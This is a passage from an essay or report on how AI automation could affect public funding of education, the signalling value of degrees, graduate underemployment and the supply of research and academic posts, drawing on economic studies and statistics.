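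Governments can also turn against universities. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán cut university budgets and the number of places it paid for, and enrolment fell sharply from the late 2000s. In Turkey, enrolment kept growing even as the government dismissed or arrested thousands of university staff and students after an attempted coup in 2016. A state that feared a jobless population might therefore pay for a great deal of study, partly to keep people occupied, but restrict the subjects that teach people to question it.

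### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have a more pessimistic forecast. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, they argue that powerful organisations, such as states and large companies, look after ordinary people mainly because they depend on them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most states live on taxes from a varied economy. Educated people earn and produce more, so schools bring in revenue.
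2. People can also make demands, because employers need their work and governments need their votes, or at least need to avoid a revolt.
3. AI becomes able to do people's work better and more cheaply. States then get their revenue from companies that own or use AI.
4. Spending on people's skills no longer brings in money, and people have less power to insist on it.
5. States compete with each other, so a state that keeps spending on its people could fall behind one that spends the money on AI.
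6. Public spending on people therefore falls, and schools are among the first things to suffer.

Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine think teachers would lose their jobs anyway, because nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

A rough calculation shows that automation could turn schooling into a net loss for the government. Suppose the extra year of schooling in the earlier example, which raised earnings by 4,000 a year for 40 years, costs the state 18,000, about the American figure. If the state takes 30% of the extra pay in tax, it collects 1,200 a year. At 5% interest, that tax is worth about 20,600 today, which is more than the state spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 800 a year, the extra tax is worth only about 4,100, and under full automation it is worth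 nothing.

However, AI could also make teaching much cheaper. If a year of schooling cost 1,000, the state would still get back more than it spent, even with the smaller gain in earnings. Under full automation it would lose the whole 1,000, but it would need only some other weak motive to accept such a small loss.

Governments also pay for many things that bring in no revenue. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never pay tax on wages again. This is strong evidence against the claim that states spend only on people who can repay them. Drago and Laine make a weaker claim, because they also count votes and the threat of revolt as reasons for states to spend, and pensioners vote. Their forecast therefore depends on whether ordinary people would keep political power after losing their economic value.

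Drago and Laine doubt that they would, and they argue from history. Bronze weapons were scarce, so a small elite of warriors could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power then became less concentrated. If robots and drones did the fighting, rulers would depend on ordinary people even less than in the Bronze Age. A parliament could still exist, but a government could ignore it without fearing a strike or a mutiny.

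The Intelligence Curse also considers the objection that AI might create so much wealth that nobody would need to cut anything. This objection has some force, because a country that now spends 5% of its output on education could keep every school open for 0.5% of its output if it became ten times richer. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might ease the pressure, but reply that neither competition between states nor human greed has a natural limit. Current spending partly supports them, because rich countries have not stopped competing as they became richer. But they also spend far more on education than they did when they were poor.

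### Money without taxpayers

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing people's work. Countries with abundant resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than similar countries without them, which economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments in the same way, but more strongly.

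By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the average OECD country, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether ordinary countries' sources of revenue become more like those of the resource states, as a sign that the curse has begun.

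Oman and Equatorial Guinea had almost the same resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared child deaths per thousand births, which fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Most people in Equatorial Guinea remained extremely poor while a small group around the president took the oil money.

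Child mortality shows whether oil money reached ordinary people, though it doesn't measure schooling. Since the income was so similar, resource money alone cannot determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats in resource states usually prefer to keep the money, but build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt. This happened in most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman.

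This is close to what Paglayan found in nineteenth-century Chile, where the government built the most schools in the province that had been hardest to defeat. In both cases rulers spent money on people who could have overthrown them. Drago and Laine think advanced AI would remove this protection, since a government could detect nearly every plot and use drones against an uprising. They also point out that a ruler who makes concessions after a revolt can withdraw them later.

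### Why studies of oil and schooling disagree

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether resource-rich countries provide less education. Thorvaldur Gylfason found that where natural resources made up a larger share of national wealth, governments spent less of national income on education and fewer pupils attended secondary school. Jean-Philippe Stijns found that countries with more mineral wealth per person tended to have more education. Lara Cockx and Nathalie Francken later found that governments in countries that depended more on resources spent a smaller share of national output on education.

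Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure resources. Suppose two countries each earn $8,000 per person a year from oil. The first has good schools, and the rest of its economy produces $32,000 per person. The second has poor schools, and the rest of its economy produces $8,000. Oil makes up 20% of the first economy and 50% of the second. A researcher who measures oil's share of the economy will find that the more oil-dependent country has worse schools. A researcher who measures oil income per person will find that it is the same in both countries, and so will see no sign that oil harms schools.

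In this example, the second country depends on oil because the rest of its economy is weak, and poor schools may be one reason for that weakness. Oil did not damage anyone's education. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Controlling for national income helps only partly, because national income includes income from oil.

Measures of resource wealth per person have the opposite problem. Countries with geologists, good universities and stable governments find more of their minerals, so education can increase known mineral wealth. Resource income also makes a country richer, and richer countries can afford more schooling whether or not their governments care about it.

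Whether oil seems to harm education also depends on how education is measured. Imagine a country that produces $10 billion a year and spends $500 million, or 5%, on schools. Oil then adds another $10 billion, and the government raises school spending to $750 million. Spending falls to 3.75% of output, which looks like a resource curse, even though each pupil gets 50% more money.

A better test would follow countries before and after they found oil, since the timing of a discovery depends partly on luck. Masi and Ricciuti used this approach to study democracy in a 2019 paper that Drago and Laine cite. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If voters help keep schools open, this result is worrying for dictatorships and somewhat reassuring for established democracies.

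### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the most encouraging example for optimists. It was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service long before it found oil. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Education did not decline, and the share of young adults with a tertiary qualification has recently risen much faster in Norway than in the OECD as a whole.

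But Norway is a poor test of what happens when a state no longer needs workers. If oil provides about 30% of its revenue, most of the rest comes from the ordinary economy, so Norway is not strictly a rentier state. It still needs teachers, nurses and engineers, and its graduates still pay taxes. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries with a different political history could easily copy Norway.

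The Gulf monarchies rely much more heavily on oil, and they chose to share part of the income through public services and jobs. For decades their governments employed many of their own graduates, while foreigners did much of the work in private companies. A degree could therefore lead to a secure job even when the economy had little need for the graduate's skills. Something similar could happen after automation if governments paid people to study, teach or do research. However, a student who expects a diploma to lead to a government job has little reason to learn more than the diploma requires.

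Even in the Gulf, where oil revenue replaced taxes, governments still needed people to run hospitals, fly planes and design pipelines, which gave them some reason to train their own citizens. Oil also runs out, and Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme is meant to build up other industries, which need skilled people, before demand for oil declines. Full automation would remove both reasons for training citizens. Even the most generous oil states therefore show only how a government acts when it no longer needs its people's taxes, and there is no example yet of one that has also stopped needing their work.

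### Basic schooling and advanced study

The motives for building primary schools never led governments to offer advanced study to everyone. According to Paglayan, for most of the history of public schooling, governments treated primary school as the end of education for the poor and kept secondary schools and universities for the upper classes. Frederick II wanted peasants to have some schooling but remain peasants. A modern government that cared only about order could likewise be satisfied once everyone could read, follow instructions and recite the national history.

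Voters have asked for more schooling than this, and they might continue to. But families wanted secondary schooling partly because it led to better jobs, and nobody knows how many would vote for university places that didn't. Parents who value their children's education for its own sake would have to persuade many others who would rather have the money. That would be easier if AI made teaching cheap.

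Research is harder to defend in an election than schooling. Governments have paid for it largely to get results, such as medicines, weapons and new industries. If machines produced those results better, a government that wanted them would buy more computing power instead of training more scientists. It might still fund some human scholarship for prestige or tradition, as governments now fund opera, but opera companies employ very few singers.

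Subjects also differ in how much state support they need. The retired bus driver can study number theory at almost no cost to anyone. Experimental physics requires laboratories and expensive instruments, and if neither a government nor a rich patron pays for them, most people could read about the subject but never do an experiment.

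## Degrees as a contest for position

A government that builds schools usually cares about what the whole population learns, but a family may care more about whether its child stays ahead of other children. If good jobs are scarce and employers prefer applicants with more education, competition between families can spread schooling even when the jobs get no harder.

### Twenty good jobs

Suppose 100 people apply each year for 20 good jobs. All 100 could do the work, but employers take applicants with degrees first. The other 80 get basic jobs.

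| People with degrees | Chance of a good job with a degree | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 33% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

In a simple example, 100 people compete for 20 good jobs, and employers hire people with degrees first. If 20 people have degrees, they all get good jobs. If 60 do, each of them has a one in three chance, and people without degrees have none. If all 100 do, each has a 20% chance, the same as if nobody had a degree, but they have all spent years studying.

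How many people enrol depends on how much more a good job is worth than a basic one. Suppose the difference over a career is 300,000 in today's money, and a degree costs 60,000 in fees and lost wages. If 60 graduates compete for the 20 good jobs, a degree brings an average gain of 100,000, which is more than it costs, so more people enrol. The average gain falls to 60,000, the cost of the degree, only when all 100 people have one. By then they have spent 6 million in total, which equals the extra value of the 20 good jobs, so as a group they have gained nothing. If a good job were worth only 150,000 more, enrolment would stop at 50.

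The example ignores anything useful that students learn, and it assumes a fixed number of good jobs, though that number may grow when there are more graduates. But it shows how **credential inflation** works, where the qualification needed for a job rises without a matching rise in the job's difficulty. Once everyone has a bachelor's degree, employers can't use it to choose between applicants, and some people will take a master's to stand out.

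The American sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that much of the growth of schooling in the United States came from this contest for position. In Collins's account, employers' requirements rose faster than the technical difficulty of the work, people learned most job skills at work, and educated groups used credentials to keep good jobs for people like themselves. But employers can also relax their requirements, and the share of American online job advertisements asking for a degree fell after 2010.

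The British sociologist Ronald Dore thought the problem was worst in countries that industrialised late. In *The Diploma Disease* (1976), he argued that these countries copied the practice of hiring by certificate when they had only a few modern jobs, which paid far better than farming. Schools then grew much faster than the jobs did. In his example, a bus company hires conductors with a junior secondary certificate. When there are more people with senior certificates than clerical jobs for them, some apply to be conductors and the company prefers them. Soon a conductor needs a senior certificate, although the work is the same. Dore also thought that pupils competing for certificates study to pass exams and learn less that is useful to them.

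In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term **positional goods** for things whose value to one person depends on others not having them. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Only part of an education is positional. If the retired bus driver understands Euclid's proof, she loses nothing when her neighbour understands it too. But if they both apply for the same job, her diploma helps her less if he has one too.

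### Spence's signalling model

The employers in the example had no good reason to prefer graduates. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that they could have one even if study taught nothing at all. With Spence's numbers, the model works like this:

1. Half of all workers are worth 1 to an employer and the other half are worth 2. Employers can't tell them apart before hiring them.
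2. Anyone can get education, which adds nothing to productivity. A unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, because they find study easier. The cost includes time and effort as well as money.
3. Employers believe that people with at least 1.5 units are worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and they pay accordingly.
4. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Without studying, the same worker gets 1, and so doesn't study.
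5. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1, and so does study.
6. Employers find that the educated workers really are worth 2 and the others 1. This confirms their belief, and they hire the next group in the same way.

Someone looking at this labour market would see that educated people earned twice as much and did better work, and might easily conclude that schools had made them more productive.

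The required amount of education could have been anything between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, the less productive workers would study as well, and above 2 nobody would. Within that range, a higher requirement sorts people no better but leaves the more productive workers with less. They keep 1.45 if the requirement is 1.1 and 1.05 if it is 1.9.

Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If no one could signal, employers would pay every worker the average, 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with in the example. But if only a fifth of workers were worth 2, the average would be 1.2, and the more productive workers would be slightly better off with signalling, at 1.25. The example also ignores that sorting people can help employers put the right people in the right jobs.

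In this model, making study less costly can raise the requirement that separates the groups, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that free teaching will spread knowledge. If study became half as costly for both groups, the less productive workers would find it worthwhile to meet the old requirement. Only a requirement between 2 and 4 units would then separate the groups, so the more productive workers would have to study longer to prove the same thing. If study became equally easy for everyone, employers could no longer use a degree to tell the groups apart. Students who have an AI system do all their coursework could make degrees less informative in this way.

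Spence also described a case in which everyone studies and education carries no information. Suppose employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is worth 1. They cannot tell the others apart, so they pay them the average of 1.5. After the cost of studying, less productive workers are left with 1.1 and more productive ones with 1.3, while anyone who doesn't study gets 1. No one gains by stopping alone, though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped together. Near-universal upper secondary schooling could in principle last for this reason, though secondary schools also teach useful things.

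### Same skills, different certificates

Researchers estimate how much of the return to schooling is signalling by comparing people with the same skills but different qualifications. The GED is an American exam that lets high school dropouts earn a certificate equivalent to a diploma. States set their own pass marks, so in 1990 a score that failed in New York or Florida could earn the certificate in another state.

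*Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* (Tyler, Murnane and Willett, 2000) compared the earnings of school dropouts who had the same GED scores but lived in states with different passing marks, so only some received the certificate. Five years later, after allowing for differences between the states' labour markets, young white dropouts who had only just qualified earned 10 to 19% more than those with the same scores and no certificate. Because their scores were the same, the gain probably came from the certificate.

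The researchers detected no gain from the GED for young dropouts from minority groups. One possible reason is that more of them took the exam in prison or in a government training programme, so employers may have read the certificate differently. In Florida, about 17% of young minority men who earned a GED in 1995 did so in prison, compared with 4% of young white men.

Later studies were less favourable to signalling. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared Texans who passed before the state raised its pass mark in 1997 with people who later failed with the same scores. They found no gain from the certificate, possibly because the Texas pass mark had been low for so long that passing proved little. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the research and concluded that the certificate had minimal value in the labour market.

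The ordinary high school diploma also seems to be a weak signal. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) compared workers who had barely passed the exams they needed for a diploma with workers who had barely failed. The two groups should have had almost the same skills, so any large difference in pay would have come from the diploma. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of such a difference. Employers may not check diplomas, or may learn as much from an interview.

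### A school reform in Norway

Between 1960 and 1975, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with municipalities making the change in different years. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used the reform to separate skill from signalling. If an employer knows that a man stayed at school longer only because the law made him, his extra schooling reveals nothing about his ability or persistence, so any extra pay must reflect what he learned. If the employer doesn't know about the law, the extra pay reflects both what he learned and what the employer assumes about him.

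The study assumed that employers knew when the reform had reached the largest municipality in their area, but not when it had reached the many small ones around it. The data covered more than 700,000 men born between 1950 and 1980. For men from the small municipalities, an extra year of school raised earnings by nearly 20% at first and by about 5.5% after 15 years, as employers found out what each man could do. For men from the largest municipalities, the gain stayed at around 9% throughout their careers.

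They estimated the return over a whole career at 7.9% for each extra year of schooling, with about 70% of it coming from higher productivity and 30% from signalling. The extra year also raised scores on the army's intelligence test by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or nearly 4 IQ points. By their rough calculation, the higher scores could account for almost 60% of the productivity gain, so the pupils seem to have learned something of lasting use.

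The split depends on the assumption about what employers knew, which nobody can check directly. It also applies to boys who would otherwise have left school after seven years, and the value of a university degree could be quite different.

### Caplan's estimate and the replies

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case for a much larger signalling share in *The Case Against Education* (2018). He told the podcast Policy@McCombs that, after setting aside what able people would have earned anyway, about 20% of the effect of education on earnings comes from skills and 80% from signalling. He added that no single piece of evidence was definitive.

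In a letter posted by Econlib (2012), Caplan listed some of his reasons. A century of psychology research suggests that people rarely transfer what they learn to new kinds of problem, though teachers often say they teach students how to think. Students learn little on average, yet employers pay a large premium even to graduates who have learned next to nothing. Pay also rises far more when people finish a degree than it does for an ordinary year of study, which economists call the sheepskin effect, after the material of old diplomas. In the studies Caplan surveyed, it was 24–58% of wages for a college degree and 3–27% for a high school diploma.

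Caplan made the same point that the example of the 20 jobs illustrates. A Cato Institute review quotes him as saying that one person who gets more education gets a better job, but that it does not follow that everyone would get a better job if everyone got more education.

Critics reply that education teaches more than Caplan allows. According to Noahpinion's *A follow up on college and signaling* (2015), college students learn to write, argue, program and work in groups, and gain other benefits that are hard to measure. Caplan called these last benefits "amorphous" and "evasive", which is a fair complaint about a theory that nobody can test. But the same complaint applies to signalling when its defenders cannot say which qualities a degree is supposed to reveal.

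Another common argument for signalling is that school must be useless because few adults ever solve a quadratic equation. The Big Questions' *The Case Against The Case Against Education* (2018) argues against this claim. Norway's test scores also count against it, since schooling can improve general reasoning even when people forget the details of their lessons.

Most specialists side with the critics. Caplan himself wrote, in a draft chapter on Econlib (2013), that very few labour economists would accept a signalling share near 80%. Fabian Lange and Robert Topel reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found little support for signalling. Lange estimated in 2007 that it accounts for at most 45% of the return to schooling, because employers learn too quickly for a misleading signal to raise wages for long.

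Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025) provide the strongest recent support for Caplan in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital*. They used an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979, and estimated how each person's pay changed with more schooling and with a completed degree. They attributed 47% of the apparent return to schooling to abilities people would have had anyway, 39% to diplomas as signals and only 14% to skills. Almost all the signalling came from the college degree and very little from the high school diploma, which fits the result for people who barely passed their exams.

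Their method treats the whole jump in pay on finishing a degree, known as the sheepskin effect, as signalling. Lange and Topel had already objected to this interpretation, because people who finish may be those who learn the most from their courses.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the percentages are shares of different totals. Kejriwal and colleagues estimate that signalling accounts for 39% of the total earnings gap, but about 74% of the gap that remains after removing the effect of ability. Caplan's 80% is also a share of the remaining gap, so the two results are closer than 39% and 80% suggest.

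The studies also cover different levels of education and career stages. Evidence on compulsory schooling and high school certificates mostly suggests that signalling plays a modest role, while the larger estimates depend heavily on college degrees. In Norway, signalling made up nearly three quarters of the return in a man's first year of work if schooling adds a constant amount to productivity, but about 30% over his career. A study of recent graduates would therefore find much more signalling than a study of 50-year-olds.

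It can also be unclear what counts as signalling. Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) gives the example of someone who gets a first job because of a degree and then learns valuable skills there. That person's lifelong gain in pay depends on both the signal and the learning, so no way of dividing the gain between them is clearly right.

Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that data can show that schooling raises earnings both by teaching skills and by signalling ability, but can never determine how much each contributes. In one case, a leading university programme in Colombia cut its required courses, and its graduates earned much less early in their careers. Top employers in the region set applicants written exams on the dropped material, so these graduates might have earned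 less because they were worse at the work, or only because they did worse in the exams.

The evidence therefore does not support a precise figure for the signalling share, but it is good enough to treat longer compulsory schooling as a real gain in people's abilities. It gives less reason to assume that the growth in university degrees brought an equal gain in skill.

### If the prize disappears

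How much of a degree's value comes from signalling hardly matters for predicting enrolment after full automation, because employers would stop paying for both skills and signals. It matters more for judging what society would lose if universities emptied. If degrees mostly teach, the population would become less capable, but if they mostly sort people, many students would be spared years of study that do little for them.

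Partial automation could have the opposite effect on enrolment. Suppose AI removes half of the 20 good jobs but raises the value of each of the remaining ten from 300,000 to 600,000 more than a basic job. All 100 people would still have a reason to get a degree, although only one in ten would get a good job. High enrolment over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that people will keep studying when no good jobs are left.

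People also compete for respect, and Spence noted that education can signal status as well as ability to work. If people kept competing for status regardless of pay, they might study for academic honours as they now study for jobs. For example, far more than 20 people could study in the hope of winning one of 20 prestigious unpaid fellowships.

But not everyone can win that kind of competition. As Tyler and colleagues point out about the GED, employers can't use a pass mark that everyone can reach to tell who is better. An honour that everyone held would lose its prestige in the same way, and the most competitive people would look for a harder one. A contest for standing could therefore push some people to a very high level, while most would have little hope of winning and might give up or compete at something else, such as sport or music. Universities would not necessarily be part of such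 a contest, since some of the prestige of a degree today comes from the jobs it leads to.

Students who only want to understand something would not need to compete. Martin (2019) writes in *The case against (actually existing) higher education* that a better job is still one of the main reasons Americans go to university, while their teachers are trained to value knowledge for its own sake. Without the job market, there might be far fewer students, but those who remained would probably have more in common with their teachers and less reason to study only what will be in the exam.

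## How many of the educated reached knowledge work and research

Jobs for educated people multiplied during the twentieth century, unlike the fixed number of good jobs in the example, but degrees multiplied faster. Research jobs multiplied too, but from such a small base that researchers are still only about 1% of workers in rich countries. The expansion of education therefore led to knowledge-intensive work for a large minority of people and to research for very few.

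### Professional jobs since 1910

The United States has comparable figures for jobs and education over a long period. The table shows occupational shares from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* alongside the share of adults with at least four years of college.

| | 1910 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 4.4% of workers | 23.3% |
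| Managers, officials and business owners | 6.5% of workers | 14.2% |
| Clerical workers | 5.2% of workers | 17.4% |
| Farmers and farm labourers | 33.0% of workers | 1.2% |
| People with four or more years of college | 2.7% of adults over 25 | 25.6% |

Professional and technical work is the closest match to knowledge-intensive work in these figures, though it also includes schoolteachers, nurses and laboratory technicians. Its share of jobs grew about fivefold, while the share of adults with four years of college grew more than ninefold. In 1910 there were too few college graduates to fill the professional jobs, and many teachers and nurses had no degree. By 2000 the two shares were almost equal.

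This is good evidence for the optimist, and graduates also had other good options, since many became managers.

But medicine and law hardly grew as a share of American workers for most of the century, even as high school became normal for young Americans. Doctors made up 0.40% of workers in 1910 and 0.36% in 1970, while lawyers and judges went only from 0.29% to 0.35%. Medical schools restricted their intake, and strict licensing rules limited the number of lawyers. After 1970 the rules loosened, demand for legal work rose, and the share of lawyers doubled in 30 years. Many people who could have done this work in 1950 probably never got the chance.

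Healthcare grew mainly by dividing up the work. It employed 1.2% of workers in 1910 and 7.0% in 2000, but doctors fell from about a third of healthcare workers to about one in 13. Nurses, technicians and hospital attendants took over many tasks that doctors once did. So a professional sector can grow much larger while the share of all workers doing its most demanding work hardly changes.

Insurance helped pay for the extra care. The share of American workers with hospital insurance rose from only 6% in 1939 to 51% in 1950. It made patients and doctors less careful about cost, which created jobs for nurses and technicians that patients alone might not have paid for.

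In universities, the expansion of education itself created jobs. Between 1910 and 2000, American college enrolment grew from 355,000 to about 15 million, and college teachers increased from 26,000 to 1.1 million. Both rose 43-fold, so there were 13 or 14 students per teacher at both dates. Enrolment more than doubled in the 1960s, and universities needed many new teachers. When enrolment stops growing, they mainly need to replace teachers who leave.

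Technical professions have kept growing since 2000. Across OECD countries, science and engineering professionals rose from 3.2% to 3.7% of workers between 2017 and 2024, and computing professionals from 2.0% to 3.1%, according to the OECD (2026). Together they make up more than 10% of workers in Finland, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, but less than 2% in India and Indonesia.

### Graduates in jobs that don't need a degree

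Underemployment means holding a job that does not usually require one's qualification. The best-known American estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. It relies on a government survey in which workers report how much education their job requires. If at least half of the workers in an occupation say it requires a bachelor's degree, the bank classifies it as a graduate occupation. It counts graduates in all other occupations as underemployed.

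In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of working graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed and 5.2% of recent graduates were unemployed, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Underemployment is lower among older graduates. The rate for graduates of all ages was 34% in June, according to Wildavsky's *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates* (2026).

According to PolitiFact, the underemployment rate for recent graduates has stayed between 38% and 48% since 2008, so it was already high before employers had modern AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

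Journalists often quote higher figures from *Talent Disrupted* (2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute with the Strada education foundation. It estimated that 52% of graduates were underemployed a year after finishing their degree and that 45% still were ten years later. But as Wildavsky points out, the study covered only people who stopped at a bachelor's degree. About 38% of graduates go on to a further degree, including nearly all the doctors and lawyers. If everyone with a further degree had a graduate job, the ten-year rate for all graduates would be 45% of the remaining 62%, or about 28%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some people with master's degrees are underemployed too.

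*AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education* (Hillman and Kirchschlaeger, 2026) cites the same study for the claim that more than half of American graduates work in jobs that don't need degrees. The study supports this only for people in their first year after college who took no further degree.

Even for the same group of people, the rate depends heavily on how researchers decide which jobs are graduate jobs. Strohl, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Underemployment*, compared several methods, using American full-time workers with bachelor's degrees:

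- **Official entry requirements.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the education that a newcomer to each occupation typically needs. On this basis, 37% of graduates aged 25 to 54 are underemployed.
- **The education workers actually have.** If an occupation counts as graduate work whenever most of the people in it have degrees, the rate is 32%. If graduates only need to be the largest group, it is 24%.
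- **Entry requirements and pay.** Graduates may be using their education if they earn around 40% more than high school graduates in the same occupation. Taking this into account cuts the rate for graduates aged 22 and 23 from 43% to 25%.

Whether a graduate counts as underemployed can depend on the method. A photographer with a degree is underemployed by the first method, because the job officially requires only a high school diploma, but not by the second, because 61% of photographers have degrees. If her pay is typical, she is underemployed by the third method too, because graduates in photography typically earn only 21% more than photographers with a high school diploma. An advertising sales agent with a degree is also underemployed by the first method but not by the second, since the job officially requires only a diploma and 70% of agents have degrees. But the third method would count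 a typical agent with a degree as well matched, because graduates in that job typically earn 78% more than high school graduates.

The second method cannot detect credential inflation. It would count Dore's bus conductors as well matched to their work once most of them had senior certificates. Pay is also an uncertain measure, since graduates may earn more because of abilities they had before college.

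The New York Fed's method is probably the most useful for judging the argument from schooling, because it relies on people who do the work. But they may be reporting what an employer would ask for, which can include a degree that the work does not need. The 50% threshold is also crude, because all the graduates in an occupation count as underemployed if 49% of its workers say they need a degree, and none do if 51% say so.

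Estimates of the share of graduates of all ages in jobs that don't require a degree range from about a quarter to somewhat over a third. So most American graduates reach work that in some sense requires a degree, which is a success for mass higher education. But a job can reward graduates without relying on long formal training and expert judgement, as the advertising agent's does, so probably fewer of them reach knowledge-intensive work.

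Britain has had more trouble finding graduate jobs for its growing number of graduates. Outside London, 42% of workers with degrees are in jobs that don't require one, up from 31% in 1993, according to Institute for Fiscal Studies figures cited by Hillman and Kirchschlaeger. Yet the wage premium for a degree held steady for much of that time, perhaps because good jobs in London kept the average up.

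### How many people do research

The world had 1,486 researchers for every million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. The number of researchers per million people varies much more between regions than schooling does.

| Region | Researchers per million people, 2023 | People for each researcher |
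|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,864 | 206 |
| Europe and Northern America | 4,358 | 229 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 2,100 | 476 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1,200 | 833 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 | 1,497 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 353 | 2,833 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 88 | 11,364 |

Researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of workers in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024. The OECD's definition includes managers and engineers who direct the development of a company's products, so not all of these people do advanced academic work. Technicians and support staff bring the total for research and development to almost 1.6%. Only five countries with full data exceed 2%. One is Korea, where upper secondary schooling is near-universal but about 98% of workers may work outside research.

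The number of researchers per million people grew by about 3.4% a year between 2015 and 2023. If that continued, one person in ten would be a researcher by about 2150, and half of humanity by about 2200. An optimist could point to this growth and note that literacy also took two centuries to spread.

Cost is likely to stop this kind of growth much sooner. The world spends 1.92% of its output on research and development, which supports researchers making up about 0.15% of the population. If one person in ten were a researcher and each cost as much, relative to average income, as researchers do now, research would cost about 129% of world output. Economic growth would not help if the cost of a researcher rose with incomes. That many people could do research only if most of it were much cheaper than today's, as number theory is, or if most researchers worked without pay.

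### Eight doctorates for one professorship

American universities awarded 43,385 research doctorates in 2005 and 58,131 in 2024, according to *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*, from the US government's statistical agency for science (NCSES). Growth has averaged 3.0% a year since 1958, NCSES reports, but it was only about 1.5% a year after 2005. Some of the growth came from foreign students. According to NCSES, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded to students on temporary visas rose by 76% over the past two decades.

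Most of these people will never be professors. In *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) explained why by adapting the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of people one patient infects. Their version is the average number of doctoral students one professor trains in a career. In American engineering it was 7.8.

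Suppose a country has 1,000 engineering professors who each work for 20 years, and its universities award 390 engineering doctorates a year.

1. Each professor trains 0.39 doctors a year, which comes to 7.8 over a career.
2. About 50 professors retire each year, since 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50.
3. If the number of posts stays the same, 390 new doctors compete for 50 vacancies.
4. About 12.8% of them, or one in eight, can become professors.

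If universities added 3% more posts each year, there would be 80 openings, enough for about one new doctor in five. Hiring all 390 would require 340 additional posts in a single year, an increase of 34%, and the new professors would soon be training doctors of their own. If professors worked for 30 years instead of 20, only 33 would retire each year, and without added posts about one new doctor in 12 would get a post. Since 1994, American universities have been unable to make professors retire at 70, and many now stay much longer.

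This arithmetic applies to any profession whose members train their own successors. Each professor can train many researchers, but only one of them can take over the professor's post. Near-universal doctoral education would therefore be possible only if nearly everyone who received it did something other than train doctoral students for a living.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation with data from 2006 to 2021. On average, 12.4% of new engineering PhDs could expect to get a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Their chances fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11.3% and 12%. The average was about 8% in biomedical engineering and about 6% in metallurgical and materials engineering. It was lower still in environmental engineering, but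 some universities report those professors under civil engineering, and for the two fields together the chance was about 16%.

The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the number of posts is steady and that engineers stay in their own field and country. It also covers only engineering, where people with doctorates have unusually good alternatives in industry. Discover's *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?* raises the more basic objection that not everyone with a doctorate wants to be a professor. If only half of the 390 new PhDs in the example applied, about one in four would get a post. In a survey of graduate students that Roy and colleagues cite, fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career, though some of the others may have given up the idea after seeing the odds.

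People who leave the university can still be researchers. The OECD counts a chemist who develops medicines for a company as one, for example, but she works on what the company wants to sell. People who want to choose their own research questions have mostly needed a university post, and those posts are scarce.

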